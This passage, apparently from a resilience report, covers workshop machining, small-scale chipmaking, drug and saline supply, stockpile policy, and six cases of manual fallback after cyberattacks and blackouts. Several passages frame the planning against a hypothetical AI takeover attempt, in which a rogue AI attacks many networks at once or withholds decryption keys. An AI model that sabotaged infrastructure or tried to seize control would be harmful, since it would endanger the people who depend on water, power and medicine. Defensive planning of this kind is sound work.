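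A manual lathe spins the bar while the machinist moves a cutting tool against it with handwheels, and a milling machine cuts the slot that locks the impeller in place. An experienced machinist might need a day to make the part, while a computer-controlled lathe might finish it in under an hour and repeat it all night. The impeller is harder to make because its vanes are curved. Someone has to cast it, using a pattern, moulding sand and a furnace at more than 1,000 degrees, and then machine and balance it.

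The best modern cutting tips are tungsten carbide bound with cobalt. They may wear out in less than an hour of cutting, and a general workshop can't make them. High-speed steel tools cut several times more slowly, but a machinist can resharpen them many times on a grinding wheel, so they suit a reserve better.

Measurement is easy to overlook. The parts of the shaft where the bearings sit must be accurate to within about 16 thousandths of a millimetre. Stainless steel expands as it warms, so a shaft still 10 degrees hotter than the micrometer will measure about 8 thousandths too large, half of the allowance. The workshop also needs steel blocks of known length to check its micrometers.

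A general workshop can't make some parts at all. It can't grind bearing balls round enough, for example, so it has to store whole bearings. Modern pumps usually also have a precision seal around the shaft, but redesigning the pump is better than storing seals, because greased rope packed around the shaft does the same job. This seal drips all the time, but anyone can replace it.

Machinists are the hardest input to keep in reserve, and they typically need about four years of training. Drawings and manuals don't capture how a cut sounds just before the tool breaks, and a reserve with only one machinist stops machining when that person falls ill.

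A manual lathe needs no software. A computer-controlled one brings it in at three points:

- The controller's firmware, the built-in program that moves the machine, could make every part slightly wrong if someone corrupted it.
- Licences can stop a healthy machine. Vendors often sell the software that turns a drawing into movements by subscription, and it may have to contact them regularly. Some machines also lock after a move until the manufacturer issues a code.
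- An altered design file could thin a wall, or leave a sharp corner where a crack will start.

Checking a part against a paper drawing with a micrometer will reveal a wrong dimension, whatever caused it, but not a bad design that the workshop has copied faithfully. A computer-controlled machine's program for a simple shaft may be a few dozen lines that a machinist can read, but a program for an impeller's vanes can run to many thousands, which nobody will check by eye. For a reserve, it seems best to build the workshop around manual machines and add computer-controlled ones for volume, with permanent licences and no network connection.

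### Microchips

Microchips are the hardest case. One skilled person can make a shaft in a handful of operations, but a modern chip requires hundreds of steps, extremely pure silicon and gases, light-sensitive coatings, and machines that themselves contain chips.

The most encouraging evidence for small-scale production comes from a student-led project at Carnegie Mellon University. *A low-cost, open-source maskless photolithography stepper for microfabrication* (Gonzalez, Bourcart et al., 2025) describes the project's machine, which projects a circuit pattern onto silicon with light, one small patch at a time. It costs about $3,000 to build, while the closest commercial tool cited in the paper costs at least $100,000. The machine can draw features 2 micrometres wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), and the team uses it to make transistors with gates, the part that switches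 the current, as short as 5 micrometres. Groups at two other universities have built their own.

The Intel 8086 processor of 1978 used a 3.2-micrometre process, according to *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021). The home-built tool makes coarser transistors, but they would still be good enough to run a pump, so transistor size is not the main obstacle.

Yield, the share of products that work, is a bigger problem. If each transistor had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, a chip with 2,300 transistors, like Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, would work one time in ten. The 8086, with about 29,000, would almost never work. At 99.99 per cent, the smaller chip would work 79 per cent of the time and the larger about 5.5 per cent. Gonzalez and colleagues say the tool has helped to make hundreds of devices, but they don't report a yield. Manufacturers raise their yield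 with practice as they move from a first design to volume production, and a workshop that made a few chips a year would get little practice.

Making chips with the tool also requires other chips. Its light passes through a Texas Instruments projector whose main chip is an array of tiny movable mirrors. The projector is frequently out of stock, and the team's suggested alternative also comes from Texas Instruments. A microcontroller drives the motors, and a personal computer runs the software. A workshop could therefore use the machine to make simple chips for as long as its stock of advanced ones lasted.

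A reserve could respond by storing chips, making older types, or using equipment that needs none.

Chips are small and cheap to store. A thousand industrial controllers weighing a kilogram each would fit in a van and might cover every water works in a region for years. However, planners have to guess which models they will need. Manufacturers typically expect the memory that holds a controller's firmware to keep its contents for 10 to 20 years, so the reserve would also need the offline firmware copies that Australia's guidance recommends, and equipment to reload them.

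The designs for some older chips are already public. *Enabling Capabilities for Infrastructure and Workforce in Electronics and ASICs* (2022) describes a project driven by Google in which the American manufacturer SkyWater published the technical manuals and model files for its 130-nanometre process. But using the files still requires a factory, and a chip factory is too expensive and too dependent on constant deliveries to keep idle in reserve. A country might protect a working factory by preparing it for isolation, but a town could not.

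*Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) proposes a middle course, in which a specialised factory makes tiny standard components and a local printer assembles them into circuits. A reserve could then store one general stock of components and print what it needed, without having to guess in advance which models that would be. This is only a proposal so far.

Float switches, relays, manual lathes and older diesel engines with mechanical fuel injection all work without chips. Such equipment wastes more fuel and needs more people to run it, and it can't replace a hospital scanner. Doing without chips is probably the best of the three answers for keeping people supplied with water and heat, because it reduces the number of inputs needed instead of stockpiling one of them.

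### An injection and a bag of salt water

Epinephrine (adrenaline) is an injection that stops severe allergic reactions. Foreign factories made all of America's supply for nearly four decades, until a federal programme brought production back, according to *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026) from the US health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR).

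The trace begins with the active ingredient, the substance that produces a medicine's effect. In the classic method, chemists make epinephrine from catechol, which usually comes from petroleum. This takes several reactions, one of which needs a metal catalyst, and the chemists must then separate the active form of the molecule from its much weaker mirror image. A reserve would struggle to do this, but it might be able to store the finished ingredient instead. One kilogram is enough for a million 1-milligram vials, so a single sealed drum could supply a country for a while if its keepers protected the powder from air and light.

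The next input, water, must be free of living germs and of endotoxins, fragments of dead bacteria that cause fever and shock and survive ordinary sterilisation. Distillation removes them. Filling a million one-millilitre vials takes only 1,000 litres, plus some for washing.

Filling is harder. Workers in filtered air pass the solution through a very fine filter into sterile glass vials, then close each one with a rubber stopper and a metal seal. A million doses take a million vials, stoppers and seals, which weigh thousands of times as much as the active ingredient.

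Laboratories then run the standard sterility test, in which they incubate samples, typically 20 vials from a large batch, for 14 days. If one vial in a hundred were contaminated, the chance that those 20 included a contaminated one would be 18 per cent. The test therefore catches only gross failures, and patients' safety depends mostly on how carefully people run the manufacturing process. Laboratories also measure the drug's strength, usually with computer-controlled instruments.

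Epinephrine can be stored at room temperature, but insulin has to stay between 2 and 8°C until the patient starts using it. A trace of insulin's supply chain would therefore also include refrigerators, refrigerant, and power at every stop.

Intravenous saline, the salt water that hospitals drip into patients' veins, is by contrast a simple product needed in large volumes. It is 9 grams of salt in a litre of sterile water. Johnson, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage*, found that a large Utah hospital dispensed 3.5 bags of intravenous fluid per admission even when it was trying hard to save them. A city of one million people has roughly 100,000 hospital admissions a year at American rates, so it would need 350,000 bags a year, or about 350 tonnes if each held a litre.

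Making that much locally would take 3 tonnes of salt and about 960 litres of distilled water a day. A simple still would use around 700 kilowatt-hours a day, less than a tenth of what the same city needs to pump its emergency water ration. The workshop would run out of sterile plastic bags before it ran short of energy or ingredients, unless it went back to glass bottles that staff could wash, sterilise and refill.

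### The American reserve of active ingredients

The US government set up the Strategic Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients Reserve during Donald Trump's first term, and on 13 August 2025 he signed an executive order to fill it. The order gave ASPR 30 days to list 26 essential drugs and told it to store a six-month supply of their active ingredients (Eglovitch, 2025, *President Trump signs executive order to fill the strategic stockpile*). ASPR also had to update a 2022 list of 86 essential medicines and plan a six-month supply for those.

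The order responded to foreign dependence. American factories make nearly 40 per cent of finished prescription drugs but only about 10 per cent of active ingredients, according to the order's figures, quoted in Carlton Fields' *Executive Order Seeks to Build Resilience in Pharmaceutical Supply Chains*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pharma Choke Point* (2026) compares the danger to China's dominance of rare earth minerals.

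ASPR put the first ingredients into the reserve at the end of 2025. By September 2026 it had initial supplies for making painkillers, antibiotics, hormones, asthma drugs, corticosteroids, and drugs that reverse overdoses and some poisonings. ASPR did not say how many months of use these would cover. IANS's *US builds emergency medicine stockpile* reported that on 1 September 2026 the White House announced another 290 tonnes, for drugs that treat seizures, infections, high blood pressure and organ failure. Weight is a poor measure of protection, since a dose of one drug can weigh a thousand times as much as a dose of another.

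According to BioSpace's *Big Pharma Tight-Lipped on Details of API Stockpile Deals* (2026), Merck promised the reserve 3.5 tons of the antibiotic ertapenem, GSK promised 98.8 kilograms of albuterol for asthma inhalers, and Bristol Myers Squibb promised tablets containing 6.5 tons of the blood thinner apixaban. At usual doses, these amount to about 3 million daily injections, 5 million inhalers, and six months of tablets for more than 3 million people. The tablets could be used immediately, but the ertapenem would first need 3 million sterile vials, and the albuterol would need propellant, canisters and precise valves.

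In September 2026 ASPR listed blood thinners among the ingredients it was still evaluating, nine months after the apixaban pledge, with no explanation in either account. Bristol Myers Squibb declined to say where it had made the ingredient. The order calls for American suppliers only "where possible".

The reserve protects against the loss of foreign ingredients as long as American factories keep working. It would be much less useful in an AI takeover attempt, because those factories depend on computers, outside suppliers and electricity. To prepare for that, the government would have to store vials, stoppers and filters with the powdered ingredients and equip a few filling plants to run in isolation. This would probably cost far less than making the ingredients from scratch.

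### The loss of an intravenous-fluid plant in 2024

In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the medical company Baxter's factory in North Cove, North Carolina. The plant made about 60 per cent of the intravenous fluids used in the United States, according to Johnson and colleagues. The country has plenty of the ingredients, which are salt, sugar and water, but the flood removed most of its capacity to turn them into fluids safe to inject.

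Baxter restarted its fastest line by 31 October, restoring a quarter of the plant's output and about half its production of one-litre bags (Becker's Hospital Review, *Baxter North Carolina site nears 50% of pre-Helene production*, 2024). Lines representing 85 per cent of capacity were running again by 19 December (ASHE, *8 of 10 Baxter manufacturing lines restarted*). Baxter (2025) said on 17 February 2025 that production had returned to its old level, less than five months after the flood, but the company was still rationing supplies to customers while it rebuilt its inventory.

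Supplies took longer to recover. The Food and Drug Administration declared the saline shortage over on 8 August 2025, according to the Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *FDA Declares End to National IV Fluid Injection Shortage* (2025). Ten days later, *0.9% Sodium Chloride Small Volume Bags (< 150 mL) Shortage* (2025) still listed small bags as in short supply. Saline had been scarce before the hurricane, so the hurricane was not the only cause. Johnson and colleagues call this the tenth severe shortage of intravenous fluids since 2001.

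Hospitals coped better than these dates suggest. Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues (2026), in *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage*, surveyed a national group of 200 critical care experts, of whom 17 answered. No respondent's hospital ran out of fluids. Hospitals cut their use by 40 per cent on average, for example by giving drugs as tablets, and five of the 17 cancelled some non-urgent surgery. Some hospitals had backup vendors, but none got enough from them to end its shortage. Because so few experts answered, most of them from large urban hospitals, the results may be too optimistic.

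The evidence from the Utah hospital is firmer, though it covers only one site. The hospital cut its use from 5.5 to 3.5 bags per admission, and Johnson and colleagues found a small rise in kidney injury but no significant change in deaths among nearly 16,000 admissions. They compared patients before and after the change, so other differences between the two periods could have affected the results.

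Savings helped so much because some deliveries continued. Suppose a hospital held ten days of fluids, lost 60 per cent of its deliveries and cut its use by 40 per cent. It would draw a fifth of a normal day's use from its store each day, so the store would last 50 days. By then, in mid-November, Baxter expected to be back at about half its output, which would have brought deliveries above the hospital's reduced needs. If every supplier had stopped at once, the store would have lasted less than 17 days, even with the same savings.

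That second case is closer to an AI emergency. The remedies in 2024 also relied on things that might not survive one. The FDA allowed temporary imports, sped up its reviews of new capacity and extended expiry dates, but an isolated region could only extend expiry dates. The Utah hospital saved fluid by changing its electronic prescribing system, watching its stocks on a live dashboard and emailing every clinician. A hospital on paper records would need the same rules on a printed card. Treating patients with drinks needs very little, because a drink doesn't have to be sterile. *Returning to the Basics* describes two Florida patients with serious fluid and salt imbalances whom doctors treated this way during the shortage.

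Hurricane Maria damaged three Baxter fluid factories in Puerto Rico in 2017. Supplies of small saline bags to the operating rooms of two Pittsburgh hospitals fell from 1,652 in October to none in November, and did not start to rise again until the following June, according to *Disruption of normal saline supply chain due to a disaster*. Seven years after the hurricane, a single plant still supplied most of the country.

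### Stocks compared with production capacity

The length of the emergency largely decides whether a reserve should hold goods or the means to make them.

| | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Everything on the list, from the first day | Compact goods such as bearings, chips and active ingredients; bulky fluids only with large warehouses | Steel, salt, glass, hand tools and paper drawings; few medicines |
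| Production capacity | Very little, unless the plant was already running | Bulky or short-lived goods, if their inputs are in store | Anything that expires or wears out, provided the plant can repair itself and train new staff |

Production hardly helps in the first month. Even a sterile drug line that started on day one would have to wait two weeks for its first sterility test results.

For a supply meant to last a year, whether to store a medicine or make it depends on its weight. It makes sense to store epinephrine, since enough for a city fits in a cupboard, but to make saline, which would fill a warehouse. The largest useful stock may be stored crops, though nobody set them aside for emergencies. Richards estimates that the crops in store in the United States in September, when stocks are lowest, could feed the whole population for 21 to 22 months. That would require strict rationing,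 less waste, and no grain for animals or fuel, and people would still have to move the food.

Over ten years, nearly all medicines pass their expiry dates and production equipment wears out. Richards cites average service lives of two years for a power station's main generator windings, three for its transformer, four for a circuit breaker and five for a motor. He gives delivery times of 8 to 18 months. At three years each, a station would need three spare transformers to last a decade. These figures are doubtful, since many generators and transformers run for decades, and Richards calls his review of isolated power plants very shallow. He allows that parts may be replaced on these schedules more for efficiency than out of necessity. Even if parts last five times as long, a ten-year reserve needs some source of replacements.

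The National Academies' *Preparedness Measures for Resilient Medical Product Supply Chains* explains that stockpiling means paying for the factory, materials, labour and storage before anyone needs the goods, while spare capacity means paying for materials and labour only if the emergency comes. The report warns that idle government factories would be enormously expensive, and it prefers paying private firms for emergency output.

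Li, Sodhi and colleagues (2022) present a mathematical model with three lines of defence in *Preparedness with a System Integrating Inventory, Capacity, and Capability for Future Pandemics*. A government first uses its stocks, then capacity it has reserved with a supplier, and finally "capability", such as a laboratory process that engineers could turn into a production line. Reserved capacity is worth adding only when it is cheap enough compared with stock. Capability is worth adding only when its cost, divided by the share that engineers can convert, is below the cost of reserving capacity. If reserving a unit of capacity costs $2 and developing a unit of capability costs $1, capability is worth adding at a conversion rate of 80 per cent, since each usable unit costs $1.25, but not at 40 per cent, where each costs $2.50.

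The model assumes that reserved capacity delivers instantly. This is optimistic even in a pandemic, and it would be wrong for a supplier that a region can no longer phone or pay. A reserve against AI takeover would therefore have to rely more on stock and on plants reachable by road than the model recommends.

Manufacturing capacity also disappears when nobody buys its products. IndustryWeek's *There Are Better Ways to Build a Domestic PPE Supply Chain* cites an industry estimate that up to 10 of 29 American mask makers had stopped production by September 2021. Capacity to make medicines disappears in the same way, but more slowly. API Innovation Center (2026), a non-profit that promotes American drug manufacturing, blames this loss on buyers who choose on price alone, and wants long-term purchase commitments. Regular sales would keep a reserve plant in working order, though its customers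 would have to accept higher prices.

### Open designs and shared workshops

Some engineers hope that small, freely published designs could replace much of this industry. The chip tool shows why, since it is cheap, other groups have copied it, and its users can inspect and repair it without the manufacturer's permission. ASPR is funding four organisations to demonstrate new ways to make medicines, and some are 3D-printing drugs at or near hospitals and military clinics. Small sites can also be spread out so that one storm doesn't close them all. A shared workshop that earns its income repairing tractors and pumps would also have practised staff in an emergency.

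This case is convincing for mechanical parts, because a machinist can check with a micrometer whether a finished part fits. It is much weaker for medicines and chips.

Purity is harder to ensure when sterile drugs are made on a small scale. The usual rules require testing 10 vials from a batch of 100 and 20 from a batch of 10,000, so a small producer loses a tenth of its output and a large one a five-hundredth. The small producer also learns less from the test, since a sample of 10 has only a 10 per cent chance of including a single bad vial in the 100. It would need trained staff, clean air and pure water at every site, and it would have fewer batches from which to learn what goes wrong.

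Small designs also tend to rely on large suppliers in ways that are easy to miss. Gonzalez and colleagues publish their parts list and instructions online so that anyone with internet access can build the tool, but a builder would order the projector, camera and microcontroller from distant factories. The small drug-making units that ASPR describes use AI, automation and continuous digital monitoring to guarantee quality. The reserve is meant to do without this technology, so its operators would have to match an experienced factory's standards by hand.

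According to Li and colleagues, makeshift attempts to switch American manufacturers to emergency medical supplies floundered in 2020. In their model, a workshop that has never made a medicine would count as capability with a low and uncertain conversion rate, and that uncertainty makes stocks and established capacity more attractive.

So shared workshops look useful for repairs and simple equipment, while sterile medicines need at least a regional plant with experienced staff. An inexpensive way to test how much a workshop could do would be to stop its deliveries and internet connection for three months while it continued its normal work, and record what ran out first. No one seems to have tried this.

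## Case reports of falling back to manual operation

Attacks and accidents have put several large organisations through a harsher version of that test by cutting off their computers or electricity without warning. Reports on these events can show that staff kept some operations going by hand, how quickly they restored the rest, and what it cost, but not how often manual fallback fails, because many failures never become public. A small factory that closes for a week after an attack has no reason to publicise it, and a utility whose staff couldn't find the right valve may report an equipment fault.

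This could distort the record a great deal. As an invented example, suppose fallback fails in half of 100 incidents, and organisations publish nine in ten successes but only one in ten failures. Readers would see 45 successes and 5 failures, and conclude that fallback works 90 per cent of the time. Failures that affect millions of people are hard to hide, so the distortion is probably smaller for the six large cases below. But many of the figures come from the victims or firms they hired, and large organisations can pay for help that a town's water utility can't afford.

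### Ukraine's power grid, 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened their breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the cybersecurity training institute SANS, counts at least 27 disconnected substations. The true number was probably higher, since one company alone listed 30. To delay the repair, the attackers wiped computers, corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, and scheduled the backup power for some servers to switch off. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't get through.

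Staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS reported that all customers had power again within three to six hours, even though the control computers were still infected. But CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, first published two months after the attack, found all three companies still running "under constrained operations". Neither report estimates the cost of the attack.

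The attack hit only the regional distribution companies, so the national transmission grid was still live and the crews had a power supply to reconnect to when they closed the breakers. An AI emergency might remove that advantage. Patrick Miller, a consultant at Archer, said that a longer attack on more of the transmission system "could have been a different story".

CISA advised operators to plan for a control system that is actively working against the safe operation of the plant, which applies directly to a rogue AI. CISA's account of the Ukrainian incident rests mainly on interviews, because the American team that visited Ukraine couldn't examine the technical evidence independently. But E-ISAC and SANS had malware samples and other technical data, and regarded the cause as confirmed.

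### Maersk, 2017

In June 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that looked like ransomware but was probably aimed at damaging computers in Ukraine, spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk. According to Deloitte, the consultancy that helped with the recovery, NotPetya destroyed all of Maersk's Windows computing. BTW Media reports that Maersk kept control of its ships but lost its booking, port gate and cargo information systems. The containers, cranes and lorries were undamaged, but staff had lost the information on which container should go where.

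Maersk staff worked by hand for ten days after the NotPetya attack. The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said it had "no IT" anywhere in the world during this period, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. CIO Dive reported his estimate that volume fell by 20 per cent. In the same ten days, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Snabe said this would normally take six months. The attack cost the company $250 million to $300 million.

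The 20 per cent figure comes from a chairman describing his own company's recovery on a conference panel, and it averages over ports that fared very differently. Three days after the attack, several ports were still gradually reopening their gates.

The recovery may also have depended on luck. A large Windows network needs a record of every user's account and permissions, which it keeps on servers called domain controllers. BTW Media cites a journalistic reconstruction, which it warns is not an official forensic account, in which one domain controller in Ghana was disconnected when the attack came and supplied the data Maersk needed to restart its core services. If this account is right, a company with offices in over 120 countries recovered quickly in large part because one machine happened to be offline. A reserve could deliberately and cheaply keep such a copy offline, but staff would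 have to update it, and each update could also copy malicious software.

### Norsk Hydro, 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware encrypted files at the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro. It affected the whole global organisation, and managers isolated the company's entire IT network to stop it spreading. Workers pulled reference manuals out of filing cabinets, and the company called in retired employees who remembered how to run the plants without computers.

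Hydro's output after the attack varied sharply between divisions. Hydro says its bauxite, smelting, rolled metal and energy divisions produced close to normal, but only through labour-intensive manual procedures. Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into components for carmakers and builders, had to shut plants. Two days after the attack, one of its units was back at half capacity, according to Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019). Hydro then expected the division to reach 60 per cent by the following Monday and reported no safety incidents.

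Hydro checked every computer and server in the company and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups. It gives no date for the return to normal. BTW Media cites a later Hydro figure of about 800 million Norwegian kroner for the cost, and notes that this excludes the cost to customers, suppliers and employees.

The difference between the divisions probably has more to do with the variety of their products than the age of their machinery. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so an experienced crew can keep it going from gauges and memory. An extrusion plant makes many shapes to order, and without the order system its workers may not know what to make, for whom, or in what quantity. BTW Media similarly concludes that the manual fallback proved that some sites had kept local knowledge and safe ways of working, but not that they could handle the full complexity of their orders. This favours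 water and electricity, the uniform products that a reserve would most need to supply, over hospital care, which varies from patient to patient.

### Ireland's health service, 2021

Early on 14 May 2021, criminals set off ransomware inside Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs public health care at about 4,000 locations. To contain the attack, the HSE switched off all its IT systems and cut its national network off from the internet. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, payroll, email and networked telephones at once.

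When a cyber attack hit Ireland's health service in 2021, doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper. They communicated by fax, mobile and analogue phone, and in person, according to the official review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). A week into the attack, the state indemnified doctors, nurses and midwives, presumably because they were treating people without the usual records and test results. No one published an overall figure for how much care continued, but The Stack reported that 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy.

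Recovery took more than four months, even though the criminals gave away the decryption key six days after the attack. The HSE had restored about half its applications after a month, and all its servers and 1,075 of 1,087 applications by 21 September. The Irish Sun (2021) reported that the attack would cost the health service €100 million as it replaced 30,000 devices and caught up with thousands of cancelled appointments. The HSE's whole IT budget that year was €202 million.

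PwC thought the HSE had been fortunate because the criminals used well-known methods, didn't target medical devices and didn't destroy data on a large scale. The HSE only periodically copied its backups to offline tape, so without the decryption key it would probably have lost a lot of data permanently and recovered much more slowly. An AI system trying to weaken its opponents would have no reason to hand over a key.

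Working on paper also left staff with extra work afterwards. In December 2021, nearly seven months after the attack, PwC was still advising the HSE to reconcile the medical data that staff had kept through temporary arrangements. After a year of isolation, a hospital would have a far larger backlog of records to copy, and copying mistakes, such as a missed allergy, could harm patients.

### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

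The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its systems worldwide after a cyberattack and stopped production on 1 September 2025. Dealers stayed open, but there is little sign that its factories fell back to manual operation. Particle's *JLR Cyberattack Pegged at £1.9 Billion, UK's Costliest to Date, CMC Says* mentions manual payments to suppliers, but no one seems to have reported cars built without the computers.

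JLR made no cars for about five weeks. On 23 September, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) extended the stoppage to 1 October. Two days later, JLR announced that it had more capacity for processing invoices and that its central parts warehouse, which supplies dealers worldwide, was returning to full operation. According to ComplexDiscovery, manufacturing began to restart on 8 October, a week after the date JLR had set. *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025) reported that analysts at the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, did not expect a full recovery until January 2026.

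The centre estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. More than 5,000 organisations lost money. Most of the cost came from lost production at JLR and its suppliers. The government offered a £1.5 billion loan guarantee to help keep suppliers in business.

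This is the clearest case of an organisation that could make almost nothing even though its buildings, machines and workers were unharmed. A modern car line typically builds each vehicle to order, so every station needs data on which parts come next.

### The Iberian blackout, 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in a blackout that was not caused by an attack. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, attributes it to many interacting factors, including rapidly rising voltage that caused generators to disconnect one after another. The grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

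Operators began to restart hydroelectric plants at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, Balkan Green Energy News reported. Some of the first attempts at a black start failed, but by 15:30 there were eight islands of live grid, according to Power Peak Digest. Operators then extended and joined these. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from the EU energy regulation agency ACER, credits both the dams and the power lines to France and Morocco with helping to restore power. The Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) called its interconnection "crucial in the recovery process".

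By 10 p.m., operators had reconnected almost half of the affected area. *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* (Meyer-Tien) reports that Portugal's grid was back after about twelve hours and Spain's after almost sixteen. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports at least seven indirect deaths, three of them from carbon monoxide produced by emergency generators. A government that plans to hand out generators in an emergency would therefore need to teach people beforehand to run them outdoors.

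Nobody had tampered with the control rooms in Spain and Portugal, so operators could trust them throughout, which might not be possible in an AI emergency.

### The figures together

| Case | What was lost | What staff did | Output kept | Time to restore | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Power to 225,000 customers | Closed breakers at substations | None until reconnection | 3–6 hours; control systems still limited after two months | Not stated |
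| Maersk, 2017 | All Windows computers | Ran bookings and ports by hand | About 80% of volume | 10 days | $250–300 million |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Company-wide IT | Ran smelters and mills partly by hand | Near normal in most divisions; 50% in an extrusion unit after two days | No date stated | About NOK 800 million |
| Irish health service, 2021 | All IT, email and networked phones | Used paper, fax and mobile phones | 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services | About 130 days | About €100 million (press figure) |
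| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Global IT | Paid suppliers by hand | No cars for five weeks | Restart after five weeks; full recovery expected after four months | £1.9 billion, across the economy |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Power to more than 50 million people | Restarted dams and rejoined the grid in sections | None at first | 12 hours in Portugal, almost 16 in Spain | Not stated; at least seven deaths |

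The costs are not comparable, because the Jaguar Land Rover figure covers the whole British economy, while those for Maersk and Norsk Hydro cover only the companies themselves. The restoration times aren't comparable either. In Ukraine it took three to six hours to restore power, while the 130 days in Ireland is how long it took to restore the computers. Irish patients received some care throughout, and Ukrainian customers had power long before the utilities had their control systems back.

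### What separated good fallback from bad

Hand controls mattered most where the service came from a simple physical process. Ukrainian workers could walk up to a breaker and open or close it by hand, whatever had happened to the computers. Jaguar Land Rover apparently had no similar fallback for assembling cars. The July 2026 attacks on American water utilities come closer to a fair comparison because they hit many similar plants in the same week. The FBI and EPA linked the severity of the damage partly to whether staff could switch to manual operation.

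Manual controls require people who know how to operate them. Norsk Hydro could call back retired workers in 2019 because they were still alive, nearby and willing, and because the plants were still recognizable to them. The pool of such workers shrinks every year as skills are lost. It is also difficult to measure how much the retirees contributed, because the same plants had paper manuals, current staff and simple products.

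Paper helped in both Norway and Ireland. Norsk Hydro's workers ran machines using printed manuals that were already in cabinets before the attack. Irish wards recorded patients' care on paper as they went, but staff could not write down the history of a patient they had never met. A reserve hospital would therefore need blank forms and regular printouts of essentials such as allergies and current medicines.

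The HSE also had no list of which systems to restore first, and PwC found that this stopped the HSE's teams from concentrating on the most urgent work in the early weeks. Under the Australian and American guidance on isolation, operators should draw up such a list in advance, and the Irish experience is good evidence for doing so.

Every organisation in these cases also had outside people or systems that still worked. Maersk had the machine in Ghana and a joint recovery team that included over 130 people from Deloitte working in shifts. Norsk Hydro had outside specialists, and the HSE had the Irish Defence Forces, the national cyber security centre and a private investigation firm. Spain and Portugal had the French and Moroccan grids. Ukraine's crews needed the least help, restoring power within hours without visiting experts, but they still relied on the national grid.

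### Whether older systems recover faster

Many people argue that older, less digital systems recover faster, and they usually cite the attack on Ukraine. After that attack, SANS warned that utilities which rely more on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their networks by hand. The US Senate used the same reasoning to justify its study of analog controls.

The three Ukrainian companies were highly automated. E-ISAC and SANS thought this made them attractive targets, because an attacker could open breakers at many substations remotely. The companies recovered quickly because they had added the automation to breakers that people could still work by hand. A utility with the newest control system could recover just as fast if it kept manual controls on its breakers and practised using them.

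Ireland's experience is mixed evidence for the claim. PwC judged that the services best able to cope with the long outage were arguably those that still relied on paper records. But it also described the HSE's computers as "frail", with old Windows 7 machines still in wide use. The HSE took 130 days to recover after detecting the attack, compared with an average of 70, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) by the Comptroller and Auditor General, Ireland's state auditor. The comparison is rough, because a national health service is presumably much larger than the typical victim. PwC itself took the success of paper as a sign of how much the health service needed to modernise.

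Maersk is the strongest counterexample. It depended on computers throughout its business, lost nearly all of them and rebuilt them in ten days. It could do this because standard office computers are easy to replace in bulk and it had the money.

Old industrial computers are much harder to replace. In IMPO's *The Jaguar Land Rover Moment that Exposed Industrial Recovery*, Craig Mackay explains that many factories run on machines that need an exact combination of drivers, firmware and settings, sometimes on hardware that is no longer sold, so restoring a backup onto a newer machine may fail. Mackay's explanation is plausible, though he works for Macrium, which sells backup software. Macrium's survey found that 73 per cent of manufacturers track a target recovery time, but only 25 per cent track how often they test recovery.

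The claim seems right about equipment with no software and wrong about old software. A relay from 1975 and a new laptop with a tested offline copy of its programs are both reasonable choices for a reserve. A control computer from 1998 is probably the worst choice, because it is vulnerable to attack, hard to rebuild, and likely to be the only one of its kind on the site. Planners who look for "legacy" equipment because it sounds safe could easily buy one.

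### When every network fails at once

In all six recoveries, a large number of unaffected people helped the few who were affected. An AI system that attacked thousands of organisations at once would take away that help as well as the organisations' systems. A government that shut down networks everywhere to stop the AI would do the same.

Specialists would run out first. Suppose a country has 10,000 people (an invented figure) able to rebuild a large company's computers, and each recovery takes 130 of them ten days, roughly as at Maersk. They could then work on about 77 organisations at a time. If 770 needed help at once, the last group would wait 90 days before anyone arrived, which is as long as Australia wants plants to be able to run alone. This estimate assumes that the specialists can travel, communicate and trust their own equipment. Assigning fewer specialists to each organisation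 would not solve the problem, because each recovery would take longer.

Replacement computers would also run out. Snabe spoke of installing 45,000 new PCs, and the HSE planned to replace 30,000 devices. Suppliers can fill one such order from normal stock, but probably not hundreds in the same month, especially if their own ordering systems are down or if nobody trusts newly made machines.

Other kinds of support are easier to overlook. Irish doctors could call each other on mobile phones because the attack had not affected the phone companies. Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers had not been hacked, but Particle's account of the British loan guarantee shows that they needed cash to survive five weeks without their main customer. In a worldwide shutdown, the banks that pay out such a loan would be offline too.

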